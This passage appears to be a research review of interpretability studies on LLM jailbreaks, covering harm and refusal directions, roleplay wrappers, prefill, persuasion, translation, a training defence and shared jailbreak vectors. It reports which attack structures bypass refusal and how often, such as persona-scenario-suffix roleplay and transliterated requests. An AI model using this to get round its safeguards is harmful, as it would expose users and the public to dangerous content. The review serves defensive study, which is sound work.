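With suffixes and templates, refusal scores were generally negative, while some harm scores stayed high. With persuasion, some harm scores also fell below zero. The team's detector, which uses the sign of the harm score, gives the share of successful jailbreaks in which the harm signal survived:

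| Jailbreak | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Persuasion | 42% | 65% | 75% |
| Template | 100% | 100% | 54% |

Suffixes almost never removed the harm signal. Templates never removed it in the two Llama models but removed it almost half the time in Qwen2, so the same jailbreak family can work differently in different models.

The low harm scores for persuasion may be partly correct. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the rewording turns a plan for hacking a government database into an exercise about a hypothetical breach and how to prevent it, which is a less plainly harmful request. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, flagged at most 18% of the persuasion prompts, so the effect of the wording isn't limited to the models under attack.

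The high scores for templates need a control. Many templates end with the original request, so the score is read from a token right after the harmful words. A harmless request in the same template might also score as harmful if the scenario is lurid enough. The controlled roleplay experiments in the next section are better suited to separating these two explanations.

### Personas, rewording and code

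*HARC* compares three other attacks, none of which needs access to the model's internals. In DAN, the attacker tells the model to play a character without restrictions. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the attack succeeds. CodeAttack hides the request inside a programming task.

The study measures each attack along four directions. Two are harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt, following the method of Zhao and colleagues. The other two come from the first 32 tokens of the answer. To get them, the researchers averaged the activations over three kinds of answer: refusals, harmless answers, and harmful answers that they obtained by ablating the refusal direction. They then took two differences and scaled each to length 1:

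$$v^{resp}_{harm} \propto \bar h_{harmful} - \bar h_{harmless} \qquad v^{resp}_{refuse} \propto \bar h_{refusal} - \bar h_{harmful}$$

Both sides of the second difference follow harmful requests, so it should mostly reflect whether the model refused.

In Llama 3.1 8B, all four directions are fairly similar at layer 12. By layer 27, the harm directions are close to perpendicular to the refusal directions, while the prompt and answer versions of each still point roughly the same way. The researchers therefore compared the attacks at layer 27:

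| Prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Both strong |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR | Below zero | Active | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Near harmless level | Near harmless level | Both weaker |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive | Both low |

The results in the prompt columns largely match those of Zhao and colleagues. A persona lowers refusal but leaves the harm signal in place, as templates did in the Llama models. Rewording lowers the harm signal, as persuasion did.

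The three attacks separated cleanly in Llama but not in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen, CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts, but DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high values on both signals. *HARC* also reports that PAIR pushed the harm signal below zero in both models, which is hard to reconcile with PAIR's moderate to high values in Qwen unless the two results use different baselines.

The model may recognise the harm in CodeAttack prompts despite the low values. The researchers computed the directions from ordinary sentences, and the model may represent harm differently when a prompt is written as code, so these directions could miss it. They suggest adding such attacks to the prompts used to compute the directions, which would help to settle this.

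### PAIR and the active refusal signal

The PAIR result is odd because an active refusal signal ought to make the model refuse, yet the model still answers.

Averaging may explain this. *HARC* plots the average for successful PAIR prompts, and "active" means that this average is well above the harmless level. Suppose plain harmful requests average 0.4 along the refusal direction, harmless ones average 0, and the model refuses above 0.3. Successful PAIR prompts that average 0.2 would count as active even though none of them reached the threshold. Comparing successful PAIR prompts with failed ones would test this.

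The choice of layer could also matter. The researchers chose layer 27 because harm and refusal are easiest to tell apart there, but activation along the refusal direction may not control refusal at that depth. Zhao and colleagues got the most refusals from Llama 3 by steering at layer 11. A prompt might have low activation along the refusal direction in the middle layers, where that direction has the most effect, and higher activation in later layers.

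The direction may also pick up something other than refusal, since it comes from the difference between AdvBench requests and everyday conversation. *HARC* suggests that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text. Such text could share vocabulary with the harmful prompts, or with discussions of danger, and so raise the refusal signal without making the model more likely to refuse.

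PAIR's negative harm signal gives some support to this last explanation. The signal is strongest in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32. In the first few layers, the activation at the last token mostly reflects that token rather than the meaning of the whole request, so the harmfulness direction may be responding partly to how PAIR prompts end. Llorente-Saguer similarly found that a full stop alone could separate two common datasets.

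PAIR's results in Llama conflict with some of *HARC*'s general claims. In its abstract, *HARC* claims that jailbreaks suppress either the harmfulness or the refusal direction, which fits all three attacks in Llama. But in its list of contributions, it claims that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. To justify its training method, it claims that they suppress this direction while the model reads the prompt, while it answers, or both. PAIR doesn't suppress it at either stage in Llama, where the refusal signal is active before the answer and strong during it.

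### Signals that return during the answer

Even when an attack hides the harm in the prompt, the harm signal returns once the model starts writing. During answers to DAN and PAIR prompts, both signals were about as strong as for plain harmful requests. *HARC* interprets this as the model recognising what it is writing too late to change its answer.

The return of the harm signal is unsurprising, because the text now contains plainly harmful material, whatever the prompt looked like. The return of the refusal signal is more surprising, because the refusal direction was built to separate refusals from harmful answers. A successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer, so it should score low on that direction.

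The refusal signal returns partly because the refusal and harm directions for answers overlap, with a cosine of 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen at layer 27. The harm direction is the difference between the average harmful answer and the average harmless one, so any overlap gives harmful answers a higher refusal score on average. In Qwen especially, the returning signal may largely be the harm signal measured a second time.

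Llama's answers to CodeAttack prompts have moderate values on both signals when the researchers read each signal at its peak token. In their layer-by-layer profiles, however, the refusal signal during these answers is negative from layer 24 onwards, so the choice of token evidently matters a lot.

The claim that the signals return too late is based on earlier research, which found that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of the answer. The *HARC* experiment doesn't test this claim. Its directions average over 32 tokens and its readings come from peak tokens, so the results can't show whether a signal returns at the second token or the thirtieth.

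### Answers that begin with the attacker's words

Prefill attacks give better evidence about timing. The attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, usually something agreeable, and the model continues from there. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied this in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and repeated parts of the work in larger ones. In the small models, prefilling cut refusals of AdvBench requests from 63–100% to 0–5%. It worked less well in two larger models, cutting refusals from 98% to 24% in one with 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% in one with 14 billion.

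This attack can't change the harm signal in the prompt, because the model computes those activations before it reaches the attacker's words. Kwon acknowledges that an unchanged reading there is therefore expected. But a probe gave the requests the models answered average scores of 0.91 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models hadn't simply failed to detect the harm.

Harm recognition still has some influence on refusal if the opening is weak enough. With a weaker opening, one model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and the harm score modestly predicted which ones it refused (AUROC 0.63 to 0.72), though the sample was small.

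Kwon added the harmfulness direction back at different points in a window covering the attacker's opening and the next 18 tokens of the answer, to find out when the harm signal matters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the direction throughout the window brought refusals back to 41%, and adding it only in the first half brought them back to 42%. Adding it only in the second half brought them back to just 6%, even at double strength.

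In this model, a late harm signal does almost nothing, as *HARC* assumes. The critical period may be even earlier than the first half suggests. When Kwon added the direction only to the tokens the model generated, and not to the attacker's opening, at most 3% of refusals returned. On this evidence, a harm signal that first appears when the model starts to write comes too late to restore most refusals.

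But that applies to the harm signal alone. Kwon also computed the full difference between the model's activations when it was refusing and when it was continuing from the attacker's opening. Adding this difference to the early generated tokens brought refusals back to 74% on new requests, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. So the model can still refuse after it has started to answer, if the intervention is closer to the model's state when it refuses.

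The opening seems to work mostly because language models continue text in the way it began. When Kwon stopped the early generated tokens from attending to the opening, the chat model's refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention was removed elsewhere, the refusal rate was 1%. In the base model, which has no safety training, blocking attention to the opening cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. So the opening's influence doesn't depend on disabling a safety mechanism. Safety training does affect what happens without that influence, because the chat model then refuses more often.

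These tests explain only part of how the attack works, because most requests still got an answer after the change to attention. Most of the detailed experiments also used one very small model.

### Harm and alarming words

Kwon also checked whether refusals respond to harm or just to alarming words, using a two-by-two test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with no attack. Each group had 120 prompts:

| Prompts | Refused | Average harm-probe score |
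|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without alarming words | 8% | 0.035 |

Alarming words made no difference among harmful requests, but the model already refused all of these, so its refusal rate couldn't rise. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without them, a small effect. Harmless prompts with alarming words drew many more refusals than those without them, but the two groups came from different datasets (XSTest and Alpaca) and may differ in other ways.

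Kwon concludes that refusal responds mainly to harm. This is plausible, but the test supports it less directly than it seems to, because both harmful groups came from AdvBench and both harmless groups came from elsewhere. Differences between harmful and harmless prompts could therefore reflect differences between the datasets. The comparison within AdvBench is better controlled, but it shows only that particular words matter little. It can't show whether harm or some other feature of AdvBench prompts causes the refusals.

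The alarming but harmless prompts drew many refusals despite low harm scores, as did the over-refusals that Zhao and colleagues studied. A PAIR prompt might also produce an active refusal signal and a low harm signal.

Another search looked for a single direction that predicts whether the model will refuse. In the Qwen models, the best candidate scored at most 0.73, while a full linear probe scored about 0.85. Kwon takes the gap as a sign that the decision is spread over several dimensions, but a linear probe also measures each prompt along one direction. If the probe reads a single layer, the gap shows only that a better single direction existed than the candidates. None of the candidates could steer refusals in Qwen, which is better evidence that the decision is spread out. In SmolLM2, a single direction was enough.

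### Instructions about the answer's format

An instruction about format can also prevent a refusal, even when nobody intends an attack. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each model received every question with and without its answer options. Both models almost never refused when the options were included, even on questions that Llama usually refused without them.

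On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the instruction to reply with only a letter cut the probability of the usual first word of a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. Presenting the question as multiple choice without that instruction left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

The refusal signal was also weaker for multiple-choice questions. At layer 11 of Llama, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form had a cosine of about 0.035, close to the value of about 0.03 for harmless prompts. The study didn't measure a harm signal, so the format could have affected recognition of harm, refusal or both.

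The researchers propose that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. To test this, they ablated the ten attention heads that most promote answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers changed little. The effect was small, and in Qwen refusal didn't return at all.

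Competition of this kind also can't explain the weak refusal signal, because the ablated heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31 and can't affect what happened at layer 11 while the model was reading the same prompt. The letter instruction must therefore also do something before these heads promote a letter.

### Translation and changes of script

Models often answer harmful requests in one language that they refuse in another. *Minionese* translated 385 AdvBench requests into 17 other languages and tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate averaged about 8% in languages with a lot of training data, such as Spanish and German, and over 70% in those with little, such as Swahili and Yoruba. But the benchmark counts every coherent reply that isn't a refusal as a success, so a model that misunderstood a request in Yoruba and wrote something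 harmless would still count as jailbroken.

To find out which step fails, the researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same sentence structure, then trained probes to tell the two apart in each language. In languages with a moderate amount of data, such as Turkish and Hindi, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.85, even though the models often answered the harmful requests. Because the pairs were matched, the probes were unlikely to be relying on differences in phrasing. In these languages, the activations contain information about harm, but it doesn't move them far enough along the refusal direction.

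In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUROC fell close to chance in the late layers. Translating a request can therefore disrupt either step, depending on how well the model handles the language. But the evidence that the models recognise harm in Turkish or Hindi isn't conclusive, because the models may not use the information the probes find.

*Minionese* also tested transliteration, which keeps the language but changes the script. Writing Korean in Latin letters raised the success rate to 98% or more in two of the models, whereas writing French in a partly Cyrillic script had a success rate of 0%. The researchers attribute the successes to a collapse of the harm signal. Another attack, code-switching, translates only the words that make a request harmful and leaves the rest in English. With Yoruba or Zulu words, it worked on 62 to 85% of requests in Aya and Llama. The researchers attribute this to a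 disruption in how the model identifies the language. Both explanations are less secure than the one for ordinary translation, because the probe results come from ordinary translation.

### Training the harm and refusal signals together

If jailbreaks work by separating harm recognition from refusal, training the two signals to appear together should make models harder to jailbreak. This is the purpose of *HARC*, which is short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. It fine-tunes a small set of added weights with a loss on the prompt signals:

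$$L_{harmful} = \max(0,\; m - p_{harm}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{refuse})$$

Here $p_{harm}$ and $p_{refuse}$ are the cosines between the model's activations and the two prompt directions, and the target $m$ is 0.5. On harmful requests, the loss is zero only when both cosines reach the target. On harmless requests, the loss penalises any cosine above zero. The researchers applied the same idea to the two answer directions. They also trained the model on refusals of harmful requests and penalised changes to its behaviour on harmless ones.

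They then tested the models on PAIR, CodeAttack, persuasion, and an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1, so the scores aren't success rates. The average attack score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest drop of the three.

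The *HARC* researchers also trained versions without some of the parts. This comparison covers three of the four attacks, along with the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused:

| Training | Llama attack score | Llama XSTest refusals | Qwen attack score | Qwen XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
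| Refusal examples and harmless-behaviour penalty | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, plus prompt signals | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, plus answer signals | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| The same, plus both | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Training on the signals roughly halved the attack scores that remained after training with the refusal examples and the harmless-behaviour penalty. But that more ordinary training accounts for about 70% of the total improvement in Llama and half of it in Qwen, so the 4.7-fold drop overstates the signals' contribution.

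The CodeAttack results give the two-step account some support. The account predicts that the training will bring little improvement against CodeAttack, because the attack leaves almost no harm signal in the prompt to strengthen. CodeAttack's score fell the least, from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen.

The answer signals defended against CodeAttack better than the prompt signals in only one of the two models, even though the harm becomes visible only during the answer. They were slightly better in Llama, scoring 0.220 compared with 0.270, but worse in Qwen, scoring 0.330 compared with 0.270. Training on both positions didn't beat training on the prompt signals alone in either model.

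The loss also links the two signals less directly than the name suggests, because it penalizes a weak harm signal and a weak refusal signal separately. The training could therefore have succeeded by strengthening only the refusal signal, without creating a new connection from harm recognition to refusal. Training only one of the two directions, or a random direction in the same layers, would help test this, but the published comparisons include neither.

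The defence is also easy to undo. Training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to return the Llama model to its original behaviour. The researchers didn't test attackers who know how the defence works, and they left DAN out of the attack tests. DAN would have been the clearest test of the account, because it leaves Llama's harm signal in place but removes the refusal signal, which is the gap the training is meant to close.

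## Roleplay jailbreaks taken apart

A roleplay prompt usually combines a character, a scenario and rules for the answer. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tests these parts separately, so its results show how much roleplay jailbreaks can differ from one another.

### Matched harmful and benign requests

The team wrote four roleplay wrappers, which cast the model as an academic threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a red team member (someone who plays the attacker in a security exercise) or a historian of security breaches. Unlike DAN, these characters have a professional reason to discuss dangerous subjects.

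They put 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, into each wrapper. Every harmful request had a matched benign one, and the models received both kinds of request with and without the wrapper. The wrappers cut the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 41–99% to 0–10%, depending on the model and benchmark.

The earlier results on templates didn't control for the scenario, so a lurid one could have produced a high harm score by itself. The benign versions add that control by placing a harmless request in the same scenario as the harmful one. Subtracting one score from the other then removes most of the scenario's effect.

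The main comparison covers only requests that the model refused without a wrapper. A request counts as reversed if the wrapper stopped the refusal and as retained if the model still refused. The two groups are very uneven in size. In Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, the historical wrapper reversed 393 refusals and left 64, while the academic one reversed 453 and left 4. Qwen3-14B has no retained group because every wrapper reversed every refusal.

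The Gemma groups are probably smaller than they should be. In this part of the study, Gemma 2 9B refused only 52.7% of the unwrapped AdvBench requests. But it refused 98.8% in a later part, which used about half of the requests and labelled the answers differently.

### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

Both of the study's measures ask how much of the difference between harmful and benign requests survives the wrapper. Let $r$ be the average activation on unwrapped harmful requests minus the average on their benign counterparts, and let $\delta$ be the same difference with the wrapper in place. The measure is the projection of $\delta$ onto $r$, as a fraction of the length of $r$:

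$$\rho(\delta \mid r) = \frac{\delta^{\top} r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) A value of 1 means that the wrapper leaves the difference along $r$ unchanged, and 0 means that it removes that difference completely. The team calls this value harmfulness retention when it is measured at the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when it is measured at the post-instruction tokens, just before the answer.

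An example with two coordinates and invented numbers shows the calculation:

| Position | Unwrapped difference $r$ | Wrapped difference $\delta$ | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | 12 / 16 | 0.75 |
| Post-instruction tokens | (5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 / 25 | 0.10 |

The real values follow this pattern. They are averages over the last quarter of the layers and over the wrappers:

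| Benchmark and model | Retention, reversed | Retention, retained | Transfer, reversed | Transfer, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| AdvBench, Gemma 2 9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| AdvBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| AdvBench, Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | none | 0.067 | none |
| HarmBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.253 | 0.403 |
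| HarmBench, Gemma 2 9B | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.165 | 0.349 |
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.180 | 0.358 |
| HarmBench, Qwen3-14B | 0.876 | none | 0.091 | none |

Retention is about the same whether or not the jailbreak worked, but transfer is two to three times as high in most cases where the model still refused. These figures use a separate $r$ for each group. When Chowdhury and colleagues used one $r$ for both groups, the gap in transfer grew, and it remained when they excluded wrappers with few retained refusals.

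The wrappers differ a good deal among themselves. This table gives refusal transfer for the reversed requests, with AdvBench first and HarmBench second:

| Wrapper | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 0.099, 0.163 | 0.051, 0.072 | 0.086, 0.148 | 0.020, 0.015 |
| Military | 0.059, 0.145 | 0.049, 0.085 | 0.043, 0.100 | 0.045, 0.071 |
| Red team | 0.146, 0.290 | 0.058, 0.119 | 0.124, 0.193 | 0.057, 0.074 |
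| Historical | 0.261, 0.414 | 0.236, 0.291 | 0.115, 0.248 | 0.145, 0.203 |

Retention for the same requests ranged from 0.66 to 0.96. Transfer was generally highest under the historical wrapper, and the three models that still refused any requests also refused most often under it. But Qwen3 answered every request under that wrapper despite transfer values of 0.145 and 0.203, so no single transfer cut-off separates refusals from answers across models.

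The pattern extends to other roleplay prompts and a larger model. When automatically generated roleplay prompts succeeded, retention was 0.88 to 0.94 and transfer was below 0.09. In Llama 3.1 70B, the red-team wrapper raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. On the requests where it turned a refusal into a harmful answer, retention was 0.741 and transfer was 0.067.

Instructions placed after the request can't change the activations at the request, which makes high retention less surprising. Chowdhury and colleagues point this out and say that the comparison doesn't isolate a failure to pass information along.

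Low transfer is also ambiguous, because $\delta$ is a difference. It shrinks whether the wrapped harmful request comes to look benign or the wrapped benign request comes to look harmful. The second is plausible, because in Llama, with a version of the red-team wrapper that lacked the persona, the automatic judge labelled 31% of the answers to benign requests as harmful. The researchers couldn't tell how many of those labels were correct.

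Both measures are also averages over a group. They can't say whether the harm signal faded on any particular prompt.

### Eight combinations of three parts

The team split each wrapper into three parts to find out which ones matter: a persona (the role and assignment), a scenario (the situation around the request) and a suffix (the task, rules and answer instructions that follow the request). Each part can be present or absent, which gives eight versions of every prompt. The results below are averages over three models (without Qwen3), both benchmarks and all four wrappers. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

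| Parts present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each part has little effect alone. The scenario raises the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 points alone, but by 39.4 points when the suffix is already there. The persona raises it by 3.7 points alone and by 31.2 points when added to the scenario, so testing the persona only by itself would make it seem unimportant.

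The parts don't always strengthen each other. Across all four models, the scenario and suffix together added 35 points more than the sum of their separate effects when there was no persona, but 9.2 points less than the sum when there was one. The persona may have some of the same effects as the other parts.

These finer comparisons depend on the judge, which marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain. If enough of those labels are wrong in the same direction, either interaction could change sign. Even in the worst case, the scenario still has a positive effect when the suffix is present, and so does the suffix when the scenario is present.

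In the table, combining a persona with a scenario gives almost the same refusal rate as combining a scenario with a suffix, but the rate of harmful answers is 15 points higher for the second combination.

### Repair and ablation

The measurements so far are correlations. Chowdhury and colleagues first tested them by changing the activations at the post-instruction tokens in two ways. In the repair test, they added the missing difference, $r - \delta$, to wrapped harmful requests to see whether refusals came back. In the ablation test, they removed $r$ from unwrapped harmful requests.

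Repair restored refusals to 100% in Llama under every wrapper and on both benchmarks, to 76 to 100% in Gemma, and to 71 to 100% in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3 on AdvBench, it restored essentially all refusals under the historical and red-team wrappers but raised the refusal rate by only 0.2 points under the military one. Ablation stopped 89 to 97% of refusals in Llama and Qwen2.5 and 55 to 76% in Gemma. In Qwen3, it lowered the refusal rate by at most 6.4 points on AdvBench and by 33.7 points in the one HarmBench test available.

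In all these tests, the team built the directions from the same requests they tested them on and reported the best layer and strength for each wrapper, so the figures are closer to upper limits than to typical effects.

Repair is also weaker evidence about roleplay than its success rate suggests. In the invented example above, the repair vector is (5, 0) − (0.5, 1) = (4.5, −1), which has a cosine of 0.98 with $r$. Whenever transfer is low, the repair vector is close to the ordinary difference between harmful and benign requests at the position where refusal forms. Adding a vector close to the refusal direction makes models refuse with or without a roleplay. Repair therefore shows that these activations can control the answer, but it might override the wrapper's effect even if the wrapper acted through some other change.

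### Held-out tests of steering

In the first version of the paper, the team computed directions on one half of the requests and tested them on the other. One direction captured how the complete wrapper differs from a prompt that has the same role and rules but puts the request last. Subtracting this direction raised refusals of held-out requests from 0.6% to 78.6%, while random vectors of the same size changed the rate by at most about one percentage point.

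These directions also worked across wrappers, but much of what transfers is a general push toward refusal. With fixed settings, directions from the other three wrappers raised refusals by 43.8 points, about the same as the 42.5 points from a wrapper's own direction in a similar test. The directions had an average cosine of 0.70 with the ordinary harmful–benign difference at the post-instruction tokens, and the part along that difference alone produced 38.3 of the 42.5 points. The transfer is therefore not strong evidence that all four wrappers work in the same way.

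The second version asks a narrower question. The team took prompts that contained a given part and steered their activations toward the average for prompts without it. They did this for the military and red-team wrappers on 258 AdvBench requests reserved for the purpose, although 230 of them had appeared in earlier analyses. This table gives the changes, in percentage points, from steering the scenario away while the suffix stayed:

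| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests | Harmful answers, persona present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 | −14.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 | −68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

Without a persona, steering the suffix away also reduced harmful answers by 11 to 35 points. With a persona, the reduction was small in Gemma and Qwen2.5, and in the other two models harmful answers did not change or rose slightly.

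This edit would not work as a defence because it made Gemma refuse nearly everything. As the benign column shows, Gemma's refusal rate on benign requests rose from about 1% to 89%. The researchers therefore present their edits as ways of finding causes.

The averages hide large differences between wrappers. At one layer of Qwen3, steering the scenario away cut harmful answers by 45.3 points under the military wrapper but only 2.3 under the red-team wrapper. Steering the suffix away at the same layer cut them by 57.8 points under the red-team wrapper and raised them by 4.7 under the military one. Two layers earlier, steering the suffix away worked on both wrappers, while steering the scenario away worked on neither. The same part of a roleplay prompt can therefore matter at different layers depending on the wrapper, even within one model.

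### Attention heads and MLPs in Llama

For the most detailed tests, the team used only Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench and the red-team wrapper. At the post-instruction tokens, they patched the outputs of selected heads or MLPs from a run without one part of the wrapper into a run with it. They chose the components on separate requests and tested them on the same 258 reserved ones:

| Part of the wrapper | Outputs replaced | Harmful answers | Refusals |
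|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Three heads in layer 15 | −56.2 | +62.8 |
| Scenario | All attention in layer 15 | −37.2 | +43.4 |
| Scenario | MLP in layer 13 | −23.3 | +27.9 |
| Suffix | Three heads in layer 12 | −29.5 | +35.3 |
| Suffix | All attention in layer 12 | −23.6 | +29.1 |
| Suffix | MLP in layer 10 | −33.3 | +39.1 |

Three heads in layer 15 had a larger effect than all of that layer's attention combined. Some of the other heads must have the opposite effect, and replacing one random group of three in the same layer did raise harmful answers by 16.3 points.

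Copying in the reverse direction had a much smaller effect. Inserting the scenario heads' outputs into a prompt without the scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 20.5 points, and inserting the suffix heads' outputs had almost no effect (1.2 points). In this setting the model relies on these heads to answer, but their outputs are rarely enough to make it answer.

Unlike steering, these replacements barely affected refusals of benign requests, which rose by no more than 0.8 points when the team removed a part's influence. The method partly explains this, because each benign request receives outputs from another run of the same request, which the model also rarely refused. Although the model rarely refused benign requests, the judge rated only 14.3% of its answers to them as useful, even before any edit.

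Chowdhury and colleagues then tested whether the scenario heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Llama refused every prompt framed as carrying out the activity, but gave harmful answers to between 53 and 81% of those framed as analysis. Copying the heads' outputs from the first kind of prompt into the second cut the rate of harmful answers by 44 to 59 percentage points. But copying between two wordings of the analysis instruction also lowered the rate by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25 in another, so the heads respond to wording as well. These tests used panels of only 32 requests.

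They also tested whether the suffix's MLP in layer 10 acts through its heads in layer 12. If it did, resetting the heads to their original outputs should have weakened the MLP's effect, but it made no difference. Replacing both together cut harmful answers by 53.1 points, compared with 40.6 for the MLP alone and 34.4 for the heads alone, so each seems to contribute something the other doesn't. The researchers caution that a failed test of this kind doesn't prove the two are independent.

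The replacements change behaviour, and refusal transfer is low when jailbreaks succeed, but the study does not establish whether these components work by lowering refusal transfer.

### Is roleplay one mechanism?

The evidence for a single mechanism is that every wrapper, in every model, left the difference between harmful and benign requests largely intact at the request but much weaker just before the answer. *HARC* reports a similar split for DAN in Llama. However, low transfer may reflect little more than the absence of a refusal. If activations at the post-instruction tokens reflect whether the model is about to refuse, almost any prompt that stops a refusal should lower them. Adversarial suffixes produce the same split between harm and refusal scores without any roleplay.

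Before that point, the scenario and the suffix take different routes. In a single model under a single wrapper, the scenario depends most on attention in layer 15, while the suffix depends most on earlier components. In the screening tests, replacing layer 15's attention cut harmful answers by 35.9 points for the scenario but raised them by 23.4 points for the suffix. Because these effects are opposite, the two parts of the prompt are unlikely to share a mechanism at that layer.

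Personas don't always weaken refusal. Qin, Lian and colleagues found in *Knowing-but-Doing* that benign personas made models safer and malicious ones made them less safe. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned the risk, but they complied anyway, which fits the high retention values.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) suggests that a persona can act separately from the refusal signal in models that replace attention with other ways of carrying information forward. In these models, a roleplay wrapper added a persona direction that pointed partly against refusal (cosine −0.30). Strengthening refusal alone left the attack success rate at 38.0%, and suppressing the persona alone left it at 79.5%, but doing both lowered it to 17.5%. In the ordinary transformers tested, the persona direction was aligned with refusal instead, so this account may not apply to the models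 Chowdhury and colleagues used.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that steering a model toward a compliant persona suppresses refusal in the late layers. Putting the refusal signal back in those layers restored refusals, but putting it back earlier did not. In Llama, by contrast, Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals by intervening in the middle layers. The two results are compatible if a persona added by steering keeps acting in the late layers, whereas a roleplay prompt has already had most of its effect by then.

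"Roleplay" therefore seems to name a style of prompt whose parts produce the same result in several ways. It is hard to say how many, because the component tests cover only one wrapper in one model. Running the same head and MLP replacements on the historical wrapper, which left the most refusal transfer, would show whether even these four closely related prompts rely on the same components.

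## Whether jailbreak families share a mechanism

A vector computed from one type of jailbreak can stop many other types, which Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, take as evidence of a shared mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, concluded the opposite because probes that predicted the success of some attacks did poorly on others. The two results are compatible, and neither shows much about how a jailbreak stops the refusal.

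### One vector per jailbreak type

Ball and colleagues collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. The types include personas, rules about the wording of the answer, requests split into pieces, translations, and GCG, an automated search for adversarial suffixes. They tested these on four chat models that are easy to jailbreak (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B) and three Llama models that resist most of these attacks.

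Each jailbreak type that worked often enough on a model has a jailbreak vector, which is the difference between the mean activations for 282 requests with the jailbreak and for the same requests without it. The activations come from the end of the instruction in a middle layer. Because each request appears in both means, its topic largely cancels out. This gave 12 to 14 vectors in each of the four susceptible models. Every pair of vectors within a model had a positive cosine similarity, and the average ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model.

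For the causal test, Ball and colleagues used 20 prompts of each jailbreak type that had already worked on the model. They subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model processed prompts of every type. In the susceptible models, subtracting even the least effective vector left only 14% of the jailbreaks working, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57 to 71%. Subtracting the GCG vector, which comes from prompts with gibberish at the end, stopped every jailbreak in the three models where they tried it.

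Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the reverse effect, producing harmful answers to 27 to 93% of them, depending on the vector and the model. Adding random vectors produced harmful answers to 0 to 19%.

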